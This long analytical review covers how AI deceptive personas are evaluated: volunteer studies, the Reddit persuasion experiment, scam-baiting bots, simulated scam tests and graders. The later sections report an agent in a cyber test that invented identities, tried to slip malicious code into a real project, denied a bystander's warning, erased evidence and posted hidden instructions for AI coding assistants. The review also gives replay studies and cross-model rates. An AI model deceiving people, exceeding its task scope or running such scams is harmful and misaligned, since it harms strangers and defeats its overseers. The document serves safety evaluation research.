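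The experiment depends on what the volunteers believed before the disclosure. Some reported moments of doubt, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. One volunteer asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. These reports support the researchers' view that the persona held up during the week. But volunteers gave them after the reveal, and a polite person in a paid study has little reason to accuse a partner of being a machine. The survey also asked volunteers how convinced they had been that the partner was human, but it first told them that this partner was the AI, which would make their answers hard to trust. The researchers don't report those answers.

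The researchers could have settled most of this by asking volunteers about their partners before the reveal. After the trust questionnaires, they could have asked whether anything about either partner had seemed odd, without mentioning AI, and then how likely it was that each partner was the person they claimed to be. If volunteers rated the model about as highly as the human, the persona had worked, and they identified the model only with the help of the disclosure. If they rated the model clearly lower, they had noticed something during the week. The question itself may make people suspicious, but volunteers' doubts about the human partner would show how much suspicion it creates.

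The answers would also show whether the ten people who installed the model's app were deceived at the time. The Gemma tests showed that people sometimes do what a chatbot asks even when they know it is a chatbot, so some of the 46 per cent might have complied with an equally kind and attentive partner that they knew was a model. To measure what the false identity added, an evaluator would need another group of volunteers who knew they were writing to a model.

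The 20 correct answers also hint at a weakness in the persona. If the study is treated as a week-long Turing test, the model's pass rate was 9 per cent, far below GPT-4.5's in five-minute conversations. The comparison is rough because the models and human partners were different. Still, people who suspect nothing for a week may be able to identify the AI once they are told that one of their two partners is one. A general warning about AI would probably help a real target less, since they rarely have a second partner for comparison.

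### What consent makes it possible to measure

Targets can't be fooled by a deception that researchers have explained to them in advance, so evaluators have to decide how much to leave out. That decision affects the targets' safety and which stages of a persona's work the test can cover.

Gressel and colleagues used authorised deception, in which volunteers agreed to take part and have their chats recorded, knowing that the researchers couldn't explain everything beforehand. The ethics board accepted that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, and that no design without deception could have replaced it. It also required an immediate debrief, in which the researchers explained the deception and offered to delete each volunteer's data.

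To watch for harm, the team also screened volunteers for severe distress at enrolment, ran software that flagged worrying words, and had a research assistant read the chats twice a day. A moderate alarm would have paused both conversations and prompted a phone call the same day, while a serious one would have ended the volunteer's participation and led to a referral for counselling. The researchers report that no distress events occurred.

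Each of these protections narrowed the test. Because volunteers had enrolled, the persona never had to get a stranger to answer. Screening out severe distress may have removed some of the people most like real victims. The seven-day limit reduced the risk of attachment but kept the researchers from learning whether the persona could last for months. People who know that researchers are withholding something may be more alert than usual.

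Even with these limits, calling the risk minimal is debatable. One volunteer described the chats as "almost addictive", and another couldn't believe that a new friend wasn't real. The monitoring covered only the week of conversation, and the friendship ended after that, at the debrief. A follow-up call a few weeks later would have shown whether anyone took the loss badly.

### The Reddit experiment

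From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview without telling its users that they were in a study. The Reddit forum has nearly four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to comments they find persuasive, so the researchers could count deltas to measure how persuasive the AI accounts were.

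In the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the first, models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which a separate model had inferred from the person's posting history. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, a model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

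The personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, the ones based on the post alone 17 per cent, and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Ordinary users' comments earned them about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Profiling individual users to personalise the comments made no clear difference.

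The comparison with the human baseline of 3 per cent favours the AI, because the baseline covers whatever comments users happened to write, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the AI with users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalised comments still did better than 98 per cent of them. That is stronger evidence, although those users chose which posts to answer. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts whose authors later deleted them. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's success rates would fall by roughly half and still exceed 3 per cent. The AI's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

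The experiment is even less informative about personas. According to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Forum members took these for real people's experiences, so the accounts were deceptive personas. But the researchers didn't make identity one of their experimental conditions, so they cannot say whether a comment persuaded more people because its supposed author was a rape victim.

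The personas also didn't have to last long with any one person. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments, fewer than two per post. The researchers wrote that no user ever suggested AI had written the comments. This doesn't show how many users were fooled, because the researchers didn't ask anyone and a suspicious reader could have moved on without replying. Reddit's chief legal officer said in a statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* that the company had detected many of the accounts.

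The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. In late April 2025, the moderators told the forum's members and filed a complaint with the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that this team had manipulated members rather than just observed them.

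According to Retraction Watch, the university first gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and the ethics committee planned stricter reviews.

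The team wrote in its abstract that the ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson, quoted by iAfrica, said the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible". Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers hadn't followed the committee's recommendations. So ethics approval alone doesn't show how well evaluators protected people. Readers also need to know what the committee recommended and whether the researchers followed it.

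The Zurich team and Gressel and colleagues both argued that disclosure would have made their experiment impossible and that the risk was low. But the WhatsApp volunteers knew they were in a study, could leave it, and had someone watching for distress, while the people on Reddit had none of these protections. Checking each comment before posting could catch an abusive message, but it couldn't show how a rape survivor might feel on discovering that another survivor's story was invented. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research participants provide a service and must know about the risks, even low ones.

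The Zurich team gained some realism by not asking for consent, because its targets had chosen their own topics and weren't trying to please a researcher. But it could have kept much of that realism by asking the moderators to invite members who would accept some undisclosed AI comments over the following months. Some members would have declined, and those who agreed would have been a little more suspicious than usual. The team could then have asked participants what they believed about each commenter, which it couldn't do while hiding the study.

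### Deceiving the scammers

Another way to test personas on people who haven't volunteered is to wait for scammers to write. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system in which a language model plays a possible victim. The researchers built it to collect evidence about long scams, but it also tests in the field how long a persona can last.

Chatterbox had 37 invented personas with accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scam accounts contacted the personas, and the system conversed with 568 of them. Conversations that reached at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days. The longest conversation lasted more than 46 days. The system could continue a conversation on WhatsApp, and its scaffold kept track of the persona's life story and local time.

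These scammers had a professional reason to be suspicious. In most conversations they tested whether the persona was real, and in a fifth they asked for a selfie. The system answered some of these requests with generated pictures. Many scammers continued for weeks after such checks, which suggests they still thought the persona was worth their time.

A long conversation doesn't prove that the scammer believed in the persona. Spokoyny and colleagues had no way to ask, so they report how long conversations lasted rather than a pass rate. A scammer with many targets might keep writing to a doubtful one because another message takes almost no effort. The averages also leave out conversations that ended before ten turns, which would include most early failures. At 44 messages in 7.8 days, the two sides together sent fewer than six a day, much less contact than the daily 15 minutes in the WhatsApp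 experiment.

Playing the victim is also easier than playing the scammer. The scammers sent about two thirds of the messages, and the system never wrote again to someone who had stopped replying, so its personas needed little initiative. The personas could also be forgetful or bad with technology, as a promising victim might be. Some scammers revealed payment accounts or other useful details, but they were hoping to get paid, and persuading someone to act against their own interests requires more trust.

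People also helped run the personas. A researcher had to approve the first ten exchanges with each scammer. After that, the model could reply alone, but a person had to check the conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer. Reviewers could choose between drafts, edit them or write their own, and the published results don't separate these messages from the ones the model sent unaided. The system's durations therefore reflect a model working with human supervisors, and there is no human baseline for how long people alone would have lasted. Two related projects, *Send to which account?* (2025) and *Anansi* (2026), also kept people available to step in.

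Spokoyny and colleagues paid about $73 for a month of model use when their system was busiest, or a little over $2 a day. That excludes phones, accounts and the reviewers' time, and a persona that has to pursue its targets would write more. Even so, the price of model access, which scam insiders described as the main barrier to automation, no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

The university's review board waived informed consent and approved the deception. The researchers never contacted anyone first, ended conversations that didn't clearly look like scams, and didn't try to identify individual scammers. They defended the waiver partly by arguing that the scammers had chosen to make contact. Yet many scammers are trafficked workers, as the researchers acknowledge, and may not have freely chosen to write to strangers. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds threaten workers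 with violence when they miss their quotas. A worker who spends six weeks on an invented victim has less time to meet a quota, and the researchers' published ethical assessment doesn't consider the risk that this could expose the worker to violence.

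## Replacing people with simulated targets and automatic graders

Gressel and colleagues needed a week of conversation, an ethics board and daily monitoring for distress to get results from 22 volunteers. Many evaluators avoid this by having a second language model play the target and a third one grade the conversation. Such a test deceives nobody and costs little, and evaluators can repeat it on each new model with the same targets. They can also change one detail of a target and see what difference it makes, which is hard to do with people. But a simulated target only shows how a language model reacts to a persona, so evaluators need separate evidence that a person would react the same way.

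### One test from start to finish

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether ten current models would run a common online marketplace scam, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. One copy of each model played the seller (the deceptive persona), and another copy played the buyer (the simulated target).

The seller's system prompt described the free furniture, the fee and the payment accounts, and set the goal of getting the buyer to send money, without ever calling this a scam. The buyer had one of four briefs. All four buyers wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery, but needed different amounts of reassurance. The credulous buyer needed only an account to pay into. The guarded buyer disliked sending money to strangers and wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again.

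The buyer wrote first, and the conversation lasted at most 12 turns. It ended sooner if the seller refused to take part or if the buyer paid, agreed to pay only on delivery, or gave up. The buyer signalled its decision with a marker that the software removed before the seller saw the message. A payment counted only if the seller had already named an account.

Software then sorted the conversations by outcome, and a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled them again from the transcripts. Under Squire's rubric, the grader was to judge how competently each side played its part, not whether the exchange was ethical. A human coder who couldn't see the models' names or the automatic labels agreed with the software on 92 of 100 conversations and with the grader on 94. The two automatic labels aren't independent, because the grader saw the software's label, though it was instructed to reach its own conclusion.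 Still, a transcript usually makes it obvious whether the buyer paid, and a second human coder, working from clarified rules, matched the first on all 30 conversations that both labelled.

The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost about $18, and grading cost at most another $15. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 got the money in 99 of its 120 conversations.

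Counting only refusals would have hidden some large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused or warned the buyer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 7 of 120 conversations. But GPT was paid in 90 conversations and Opus in 25, because Opus usually agreed to wait until delivery to be paid. In 133 conversations, the sellers recognised the scam and took the money anyway, sometimes after reasoning that they intended to deliver, although no model had any furniture.

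Squire recommends scoring what happens to the target's money, which is a better guide to harm than a refusal rate, but the score also depends on the simulated buyer. Squire concludes that models' willingness, and no longer their capability, limits such scams. The test supports this only for buyers instructed to want the furniture and to expect to pay for delivery.

### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

The closest earlier test is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark". In the UK AI Security Institute's version, *Make Me Pay*, the mark has $100 and can donate some or all of it, according to the documentation. According to Squire, the con artist knows its role from the start, while the mark believes it has just received a windfall and should spend it rationally. OpenAI scored how often the mark paid and how much.

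OpenAI used the test on o1, a reasoning model it released in late 2024. Sherwood News reported that o1 obtained money about 25 per cent of the time before OpenAI added its safety mitigations and about 11 per cent afterwards. The lower figure could mean that o1 had become less persuasive or that it more often declined to try. An evaluator would also need to count refusals to tell which.

In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without making it suspicious. Sherwood News reported that o1 succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The game tests whether a model can steer a conversation covertly, which a con artist must also do, but the target loses nothing by saying a word. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could persuade someone to hand over money.

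Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, and OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a page of models' scores over time, lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 60 per cent on MakeMeSay. The page had gone 13 months without an update.

### Refusal and success in system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's testing. Some tests in recent cards measure whether a model refuses to help with deception, while others that sound similar measure how well it carries out the deception.

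The conversation tests in Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) measure refusal. A second Claude model plays a user who gradually reveals a harmful purpose, and the model under test should stop helping. The simulated person is therefore someone who wants to operate personas, not someone the personas would target. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 also measures refusal, by checking that the model doesn't comply with requests for prohibited content such as illicit advice.

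Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how successfully a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of Anthropic's earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model was scored by the share of 70 success criteria it met.

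| Model | Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Requests for prohibited content | Refusal | OpenAI considers its standard set nearly saturated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 120 conversations about election manipulation | Refusal | Appropriate throughout in 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 160 conversations about influence operations | Refusal | Helped with a campaign's messaging but declined to disguise its accounts as independent voices |
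| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated influence campaign | Success, except where the model refuses | Needed substantial human direction; the fully trained version refused |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Simulated influence campaign | Success | Helpful-only version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 |

The fully trained version of Mythos Preview completed almost none of the campaign because it refused from the start, so its result doesn't measure its ability. The helpful-only version is more informative, and according to the summary, the model still couldn't manage personas and networks effectively on its own. The ranking of Opus 5.5 shows progress since Opus 5, but not whether either model has overcome that limitation.

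Refusal scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fable 5.1 test, Anthropic counts partial help as harmful, including help with ordinary-looking tasks such as debugging code. A model could therefore score badly for fixing a program for someone who later turned out to run fake accounts, even if it would be very bad at posing as one of those accounts itself. Looking at only one kind of result can also hide part of the change between models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in its influence-operations conversations, while the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 did better at running a campaign.

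None of these scores measures whether an individual would come to trust a persona, because the conversation tests have no target and the campaigns aim at an audience rather than one person.

### Testing persistence with generated histories

A persona that has to last for weeks is slow to test, even with volunteers. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) shortened the work by letting the model write most of the conversation itself, a method first called the self-directed Turing test.

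Each model received 100 turns of a real person's chat history and instructions to write in that person's style. In the long version of the test, the model then wrote both sides of another 100 turns, in blocks of ten on different topics, before chatting with a real person for ten turns. A total of 236 volunteers served as judges, comparing those ten turns with a conversation between two people on the same topic and deciding which one involved a machine.

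| Model | Pass rate at 3 turns | Pass rate at 10 turns | Pass rate at 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

The fall between 10 and 110 turns is the most useful result because the judges read ten turns in both cases, so something about the generated history made the models easier to recognise. One likely cause is that the models began to imitate their own writing, since their messages grew longer relative to those of the person they were imitating. A real correspondent might have slowed this drift by continually adding human messages to the conversation.

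The judges saw only the last ten turns, so they couldn't notice if, for example, the model had given itself a different job on turn 40. The test therefore measures consistency of style but not of facts. A pass rate of 13 per cent doesn't predict that a persona will fail with real people. The volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment trusted the agent despite its forgetfulness, and they weren't comparing it with a human conversation on the same topic. The models Wu and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

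Developers' newer measures of drift mostly track a model's own character. Anthropic scores "character drift", the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions, as part of an automated audit with about 3,200 investigations per model. Claude Opus 5 did better on this measure than three other recent Claude models. That doesn't show how well it would sustain an invented identity, because a model with a very stable character might keep slipping back into that character.

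To measure self-contradiction directly, an evaluator could record what the persona claims about its life, have the target ask about some of those claims many turns later, and count the conflicting answers. Counting conflicts suits an automatic grader better than most tasks because the grader only has to compare two statements, not judge how human they sound.

### Targets that don't behave like people

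The instructions given to a simulated target can change a result more than the choice of persona model does. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,648 scam conversations in English and Chinese, using eight models and ten types of fraud. Two trained annotators checked each outcome. The scammer succeeded in 4.1 to 5.4 per cent of conversations, depending on the language, compared with 61 per cent in Squire's test.

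One test limited conversations to 10 turns and the other to 12. But Squire's buyers had decided they wanted the furniture, whereas Yuan and colleagues' targets were ordinary users in a potentially suspicious situation. About a third of those targets identified the scam outright. More than a fifth of the conversations broke down, mostly because of a model's safety training.

The studies also used different models and scams, so the briefs may not explain the whole gap. Squire's results isolate the effect of the brief better, because the same sellers faced all four buyers. When a seller played its role, the cautious buyer paid in 92 per cent of conversations and the guarded buyer in 21 per cent. An evaluator can therefore greatly change a compliance rate by rewriting a few lines about the target.

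Even the guarded buyer was easier to fool than it looked. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of its conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid in all 16. Squire takes this as a sign that asking for someone's identity offers little protection. However, every number the sellers invented was in the 555 range reserved for fiction, which many Americans would recognise. A suspicious person could also have called the number before paying, but the buyer couldn't because the chat was the only channel.

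Other mistakes were specific to language models. Meta's Muse Spark sometimes broke out of the seller's role to warn the buyer about scams. In one of these conversations the buyer, played by the same model, mistook the warning for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's behaviour), ignored it and paid. Muse buyers reasoned about warnings this way in 35 conversations, whereas people who ignore fraud warnings do so for other reasons.

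When the same model plays both seller and buyer, a high compliance rate may come from a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. Training a model to be more suspicious would also make it look like a safer seller, because it would be harder to cheat as a buyer. Squire acknowledges this and suggests using one fixed buyer model in future. Yuan and colleagues paired each model with every other model in both roles, so evaluators can see whether a scammer succeeds only against certain targets. Their selection of models was less balanced, because they left out OpenAI's GPT models for refusing at the first turn.

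A simulated target can also reveal that it is artificial. In 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read the seller's reasoning, the seller suspected a test, sometimes because a payment address used a domain reserved for examples. Yuan and colleagues required bracketed placeholders instead of account numbers and verification codes, which kept the conversations harmless but may have made them look staged. Removing such clues may not stop a model from recognising a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in Anthropic's card that Claude Opus 5, when asked to compare pairs, could tell real usage data from synthetic copies with 95 per cent accuracy. That result comes from tests of research sabotage, but simulated chats could well have similar flaws.

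### Graders that miss what people notice

An automatic grader can check whether a buyer paid much more easily than it can judge whether a persona seems human. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Qwen-110B judge the same conversations as their human volunteers. After three turns, GPT-4's pass rate was 51.9 per cent with the human judges and 52 and 56 per cent with the two model judges. After 110 turns, it had fallen to 13.3 per cent with the human judges, but only to 36 and 32 per cent with the model judges.

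The gap was even wider for the other two models. Each figure from a model judge is based on only 25 pairs of conversations, but both judges were far more lenient than people were towards all three models at 110 turns. An evaluator who had checked these judges on short conversations would have wrongly trusted them on long ones.

Graders may also reward fluent or lengthy text. After three turns, both model judges gave their highest pass rate to Qwen, which human judges had ranked last and whose messages were longest relative to those of the person it imitated. This evidence is weak because the differences amounted to a few conversations. Graders may also favor models from their own family. Squire's grader was a Claude model that assessed two other Claude models, and the human check covered ten conversations from each, too few to detect a slight preference.

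### Checking simulated targets against people

Squire's human coders confirmed that the simulated buyers paid in the transcripts, but an evaluator needs to put people in the buyer's place to find out whether they would pay.

To check the simulation, evaluators could choose several models whose simulated scores are far apart and have each run the same persona, with the same instructions and turn limit, against volunteers who have agreed to some deception. The volunteers could receive a small bonus to keep or spend. If the models ranked in the same order as in the simulation, evaluators could use simulated targets to compare models. They could use simulated targets to estimate compliance rates only if the rates also matched. They would have to repeat the check for different kinds of people and requests.

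Neither Squire nor Yuan and colleagues ran such a check. Squire says the payment rates aren't comparable to those of real people, and Yuan and colleagues leave the comparison with human responses to future work. TakeOverBench calls on researchers to test new models' persuasive abilities on people regularly. Wu and colleagues come closest with their comparison of judges, but it validates the graders, not the simulated targets.

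Evaluators could start testing simulations without deceiving anyone new. Google's Hidden Agenda test already provides human click rates for four models. Evaluators could run those that are still available against simulated participants and check whether they rank in the same order. Four models are too few to prove that a simulation works, but if it ranked the model that was least successful with humans first, evaluators would know not to rely on it.

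## Agents that invent identities without being asked

Nearly every persona described so far came from a test in which someone gave a model a character to play or a target to win over. Such tests reveal little about how often a model deceives people without being asked. An agent with a hard task and internet access may invent an identity because one would be useful. The best-documented case happened by accident in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can hack.

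### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real organisations' systems. In each run, an agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had open internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

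AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took on the live internet, outside the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had first tried the methods the exercise intended, and failed. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, describes how it then chose two software developers who had nothing to do with the test. By coincidence, one project's name matched the theme of the exercise, and a developer's email provider appeared in the agent's network records. The agent concluded that if it could get malicious code into software that one of the developers maintained, a machine inside the exercise would eventually install it.

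The agent researched both developers, including the hours when its target was likely to be online. It also needed an account on GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub immediately suspended the agent's first two accounts, according to an edited version of its working notes published in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A third account lasted, and the agent used it to propose a code change that hid the malicious part behind a genuine bug fix.

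When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the visible history of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had checked the change and considered it safe, and used the first account to thank the second for an independent check. The agent also sent the developers files and messages under invented identities. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that it signed one bug report in Danish for a maintainer who spoke the language. The agent also considered returning under a new name.

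The maintainer refused the change. The attempt had lasted 34 hours, and AISI has found no evidence that it caused real-world harm.

### What one failed deception can measure

The agent built several identities, used them to contact strangers, and kept the deception going for more than a day. Tests on volunteers don't include contact with strangers. These strangers hadn't volunteered, because AISI hadn't planned a test on people.

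The agent failed at the last stage, where it had to use the trust it had tried to build. But the refusal doesn't show whether the maintainer recognized the personas as fake. A maintainer can reject malicious code after reading it, whoever seems to have sent it, and AISI doesn't report asking what the maintainer believed about the accounts. The incident therefore doesn't provide a pass rate. It is also weak evidence of how the same personas would have fared with someone who had nothing to inspect, such as the target of a romance scam.

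The incident shows that a model can choose to deceive a real person and persist when challenged, but it gives almost no indication of how often that happens. The count of 17 actions against two isn't a reliable comparison between the models, because most of the 17 came from one agent and, as The Hacker News points out, AISI hasn't shown that the two models worked under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

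AISI also gives reasons to think that its own setup encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going outside the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with the correct instructions did the same. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models with safety training. The system prompt also described a hacking competition and urged the agent to try other methods if the first one failed.

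The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, and its notes called them "personas". If the agent took them for scripted characters, it was closer to playing a game than to lying, although the maintainer received the same messages either way. Anthropic nevertheless described the manoeuvre as a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal evaluations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

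### Replaying the attack

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published experiments to find out why the agent had done it. Both used replays, in which researchers restart a model from a saved point in an earlier run, often with one detail changed. Researchers can use replays to collect many samples of a decision that happened only once and to test whether a particular piece of information would have changed it.

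Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs and examines the fake-account run in most depth. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript. Those replays started from a history that had already led to one attack, and only nine of the 43 original runs contained any unsanctioned action, so the 83 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people during such exercises.

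Warnings worked much better before an attack began. According to Infobae, when Anthropic edited the agent's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to the agent's progress notes, which made its chosen course look already validated.

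AISI's result seems at first to contradict the effect of the early warning. A long-running agent summarises its own progress when the full record becomes too long to keep. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent proposed its malicious code change and replaced wording that wrongly described the developers as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including evidence that the maintainer was an unconnected person and statements that the developers were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while software without internet access simulated the results of its actions.

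Mythos 5 kept attacking no matter how many clarifications the researchers added. With all 16, it attacked in every one of the 25 replays. The researchers defined attacking fairly broadly, to include preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one.

The two findings are consistent because AISI's replays began after the attack had started. By then the agent had opened its fake account and posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The clarifications therefore came at a stage when Anthropic also found that evidence made little difference. The edits differed between the two investigations, so timing may not fully explain the difference in results. A direct test would insert the same warning at several points in the same run, from the first search for targets to the last message to the maintainer.

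A direct order worked much better than facts about the people Mythos 5 might hurt, which had no visible effect at this stage. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the agent not to attack the developers and to undo what it had already done, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The researchers find those three worrying, with good reason, since the order was so clear. But the other 22 show that a prohibition can stop the agent even after it has started.

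### What the model said when asked

AISI also stopped the run at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task from the same notes instead, it still carried out the attack.

The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim than the one in newspaper summaries, that a model knew it was causing harm and did it regardless, because the answers and the attacks came from separate replays. Asking about harm draws a model's attention to it, and an agent busy with a task may never consider the question on its own. Across the models AISI tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking replays included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Many attacks therefore look more like a failure to consider the consequences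 than a decision to accept them.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Asking a model whether it would deceive someone is therefore a poor substitute for a persona evaluation that gives it the opportunity to do so.

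When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often reasoned badly. In 90 per cent of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so favoured continuing with the task.

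The researchers regard this as "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that suits the task shapes how the model reads the evidence. One weakness is that the maintainer was human, so a poor argument for that fact would have been easier to overlook. Another experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, but in 18 of 25 replays, another model that assessed what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack judged that the evidence pointed the other way.

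Anthropic had seen a similar incident earlier, when Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a different test. Anthropic's first explanation was that the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. The same caution applies to every study that infers a model's intentions from its written reasoning, including AISI's.

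### How often other models do it

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment, so no message reached a real person. The researchers recorded how far each agent went against people outside the exercise. The stages, in order, were investigating them, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code.

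| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
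| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried at least once to deliver malicious code, so the incident was not limited to one run or one developer. The other two, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, made no attempts, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reported obstacles and might attempt the attack if they were removed.

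For a persona evaluation, how often an agent invents an identity matters more than how often it influences a reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs (27 per cent) but went on to influence a reviewer in only 11. The two rates were closer together in the other models. Opus 4.8 wrote so much that 153 of its runs reached the limit of what it could process, and longer runs might have produced more attempts to influence a reviewer.

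A fake identity in such a test may be little more than a made-up name, because an agent needs an account to propose a code change and an account needs a name. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the agent used the account to pass itself off as a person, for example by claiming to be an ordinary user of the software. Sign-up checks also affect how often agents create fake identities. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up after failing to get an email address and a GitHub account. The same model would have had a higher rate in a simulation where anyone can register.

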